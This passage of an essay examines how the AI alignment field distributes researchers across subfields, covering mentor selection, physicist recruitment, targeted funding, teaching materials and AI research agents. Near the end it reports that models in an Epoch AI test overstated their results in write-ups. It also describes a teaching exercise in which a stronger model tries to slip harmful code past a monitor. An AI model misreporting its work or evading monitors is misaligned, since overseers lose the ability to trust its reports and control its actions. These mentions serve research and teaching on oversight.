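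A smaller correction is safer. If the planner puts 65 people on the favoured problem instead of 80, the result is 22.0 if the planner is right and 19.9 if wrong, and the planner needs to be right only about 61 percent of the time. Moving the portfolio gradually seems sensible because alignment experts disagree so much about which problems matter most.

Averaging the experts' ratings also has a drawback, because it can exclude a mentor whom some of them rate very highly. If four advisers each give a mentor 7 out of 10, the mentor meets the threshold that MATS used in winter 2024–25. If two advisers give another mentor 10 and the other two give 3, the average is 6.5, so this mentor gets in only if MATS uses its discretion. Agent foundations probably divides experts this way. A programme could let each adviser choose one mentor outright, which would protect work that a few experts consider vital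 but also let in some that most consider hopeless.

Advisers and funders may also make the same mistakes. Kidd told Haimes that MATS built its panel from the kind of experts Coefficient Giving consulted about grants, and that this helped it win the funder's trust. He denied that funders choose the mentors. But if these experts share a blind spot, a project they underrate could lose both its grant and its fellows. MATS reduces this risk a little by giving other programmes the names of good mentors it has no room for, at least 100 by Kidd's estimate.

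Outsiders can't easily judge the panel because MATS doesn't name its members. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd compares this anonymity to that of peer reviewers and says that advisers might be less frank if they feared reprisals. Habryka replies that MATS's published statistics give him little basis for checking its decisions, and suggests letting advisers volunteer to be named. Even a partial list would help people see which views of alignment the panel leaves out.

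### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth would rather recruit different people than redistribute current researchers. *The Field of AI Alignment* estimates that making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. A doctorate isn't essential, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. But he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, gives people less general technical skill than one in physics.

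He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field. If everyone in it works on hard problems, they might recognise progress on those problems sooner and reward it instead of toy results like Bob's.

The evidence that the hard problems need such people is mostly Wentworth's impression. In an exchange with Kidd, he said that people in agent foundations and more general interpretability seemed noticeably smarter or more experienced than people in oversight, control and evaluations. He added that the most able fellows he had met were at PIBBSS, a smaller programme that supports more speculative research. Kidd replied that the latest PIBBSS cohort had only 12 fellows, while MATS had 90, and that the 12 oldest MATS fellows had an average age of 36. He also denied that frontier work in the popular subfields is easier. He thinks these subfields get more money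 because their projects have a clearer scope and because people disagree about what AI will be like.

As a quick test, Wentworth proposed comparing fellows' scores on standardised university admission tests across subfields. MATS doesn't collect those scores, and many of its applicants get full marks on the programming and aptitude tests it does use, so those tests are too easy to show whether the strongest people choose different subfields. Despite the disagreement, Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 of the money he allocates as a grantmaker. He reasoned that some of its research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects.

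Several new programmes come close to what Wentworth proposed. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* (2026) describes a month-long course and a fellowship run by Iliad, which also runs the alignment theory conference of the same name. The course selects for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. For its later programmes, Iliad says it selects on "estimated mathematical strength". When Iliad added three more fellowship cohorts for late 2026, it cited the number and quality of its applicants, which suggests that plenty of mathematically strong people are willing to try alignment. The community is still small; according to Udell, a 2026 conference on agent foundations had room for about 35 people.

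In a six-week residency that Iliad runs with PIBBSS, experienced academics use mathematics they already know to write a proposal for alignment research. Iliad then helps them apply to outside funders. If the penalty for changing subjects grows with the distance moved, as Hill and colleagues found, this should work better than asking people to start again. But this approach also makes it tempting to choose an alignment problem because it fits the mathematics.

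Wentworth's test for recruits has a similar weakness. He wants people who see a way into the hard problems, but a physicist may see one because the problem resembles something physicists have already solved. If the resemblance is superficial, the physicist ends up working on another tractable problem instead of the hard one. This mistake would be harder to notice in a separate community. The phage group is a cautionary example, since Olby concluded that the physicists with a major influence on molecular biology were those who immersed themselves in biology. Iliad seems to have avoided complete separation, because its course covers interpretability and scalable oversight as well as agent foundations.

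Theory fellows also need time, and most fellowships last only about three months. One MATS mentor has tried to relieve the pressure this creates by choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without producing anything others could easily judge. These fellows will still need funding afterwards. Support for several years gives more protection. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, its highest-ranked doctoral students can get up to $40,000 a year in extra living expenses for up to three years. The foundation specialises in how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, so it is also an example of how one funder can sustain a small subfield.

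None of these programmes has existed in its present form long enough to show whether its recruits make progress. One reviewer of Wentworth's post called his proposed solutions "fairly misguided". But Iliad is currently small enough that trying them takes few people away from anything else.

### Paying people to change direction

Funders can invite proposals on topics they consider neglected. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research and listed 21 areas it wanted to support. Several were kinds of interpretability, while others were theoretical. Newcomers can see from such a list that they can expect support outside the best-known subfield, but the balance changes only if the money goes to different areas than before.

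The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its research agenda has sections on complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and learning theory as well as interpretability. A complexity theorist can therefore find a suitable question without first learning the vocabulary of agent foundations. By February 2026 the project had grown to about £27 million and had chosen around 60 proposals. It will take longer to find out how many of these researchers would have worked on alignment anyway, and how many will continue when their grants end.

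*The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) measured how medical scientists respond to such offers. The NIH lets scientists propose most projects themselves but also sets money aside for particular topics. Myers used these targeted grants to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Even a small change, of one standard deviation in his measure of topic similarity, required a substantial amount. But the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, and Myers concluded that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

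Part of the expense goes to people who don't need persuading. Suppose a funder gives ten people $200,000 each to work on a neglected topic, and six of them would have worked on it anyway. The funder has spent $2 million to move four people to the topic, or $500,000 each. Applicants may also describe their existing work in the funder's terms, as some cancer researchers perhaps did when the NIH began to record oncogene projects. A funder can check for this by comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers.

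Steering newcomers to a different subfield should cost less than Myers's estimate implies, because they have less to give up. This is a reason to spend the money on people choosing their first subfield. Mathematicians with university posts are probably more like the scientists Myers studied, though they have no laboratory to re-equip.

Funders also have to find people who can use the money. Kidd told Haimes that it is very hard for funders to find good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed, although he believes some deserving projects go unfunded. If he is right, many neglected areas need researchers and founders more than money. Alternatively, funders and their advisers may fail to recognise good projects in unfamiliar areas because they all judge projects by similar standards.

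Other funders may push in the opposite direction. OpenAI started a safety fellowship in September 2026 that prioritizes empirically grounded work, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. A charity that pays for ten more theorists can't do much to change the field's balance between theory and experiment if companies pay for 100 more experimenters. It can still keep theoretical work going, which may be a more realistic aim.

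### Making neglected subfields easier to learn

Better teaching materials for other subfields remove an advantage that interpretability has for reasons unrelated to its importance. They also reach the many people who write safety papers but have no visible link to a safety organisation or funder. A doctoral student who never applies to MATS may well work through a free tutorial.

AI control is probably the best place to start. Its researchers already share experiment software such as ControlArena. A beginner's course could provide a weak model to act as a monitor and a stronger one that tries to get harmful code past it, then ask students to improve the monitor. They would have a measurable result within days, as with Nanda's happiness vector. When the stronger model adapted, they would also learn what makes the problem difficult.

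The evidence that good teaching would attract people to a neglected subfield is suggestive but thin. Interpretability and Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces were both taught well and attracted many people, but each also had other advantages. A programme could test the effect fairly cheaply by publishing a course for one neglected subfield and comparing the change in applications with that in a similar subfield without a new course.

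For agent foundations, Udell points readers to the materials from Iliad's course. Theory is harder to turn into exercises because a course can teach the existing theorems without preparing people to decide what to prove. Good materials could recreate the same distortion inside each subfield if newcomers extend the exercises instead of asking what the subfield needs. Course authors could reduce this risk by ending with an unsolved problem and an explanation of why earlier attempts failed.

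### What AI agents change

Much of the advice to newcomers assumes that they will run experiments themselves, but AI agents can now do a good deal of this work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied by task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

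Agents were much less successful at inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved only 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, respectively. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

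It may seem obvious that people should leave well-defined experiments to agents and move to harder problems. But this depends on whether agents replace researchers or make each of them more productive. In the invented field, where the hard problem has a weight of 2, the best division puts 20 people on the tractable problem. Suppose agents do the work of ten extra researchers there, whoever else is present. Total progress is then

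√(*x* + 10) + 2√*y*

and the best number of people on the tractable problem falls to 12. If the agents do the work of 25 researchers, it falls to zero.

Now suppose that agents multiply what each person can do. A typical project on either problem takes ten weeks, with eight spent on experiments for the tractable problem and two for the hard one. If agents make experiments four times as fast, the tractable project takes 4 weeks and the hard one takes 8.5. Researchers on the tractable problem become 2.5 times as productive, and those on the hard problem only about 1.2 times. The best number of researchers on the tractable problem then rises from 20 to about 35, because each person there achieves much more.

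Both kinds of change are probably happening. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that experienced people are directing many agents. A newcomer who carries out a mentor's well-defined project is easier to replace. Newcomers also have less money to spend on agents. Over 21 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000, or six times the monthly computing allowance that MATS gives a fellow. Empirical work could therefore remain valuable but become harder for newcomers to enter.

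Programmes may need to look for different people. Kidd thinks mentors might again put more weight on strategic understanding as AI takes over the work of "iterators", his term for people who develop existing agendas through experiments. He also expects more demand for people who can manage growing organisations and for those who propose theoretical ideas that agents can test. This would partly reverse the shift towards empirical skill that he described at MATS.

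Mathematical skill may not protect theorists for long, because AI systems have also become very good at proving theorems. It is harder to hand AI the job of deciding which theorems would help us understand a real system. James Lucassen, who discussed this with Kidd, thinks one of the better reasons to train people in agent foundations now is that somebody will have to oversee such work when AI does it. The value of that training depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own. A few dozen experts might be enough to check the work, whereas developing the whole subject without AI would take many more.

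Agents could also make it harder to become an expert. A beginner who has an agent do the tiny projects Nanda recommends may finish more of them but get less practice at noticing mistakes. Since the models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results, a fellowship could give applicants an agent's write-up and data and ask them to find what is wrong. This would test judgement in any experimental subfield, and applicants wouldn't need to have chosen one.
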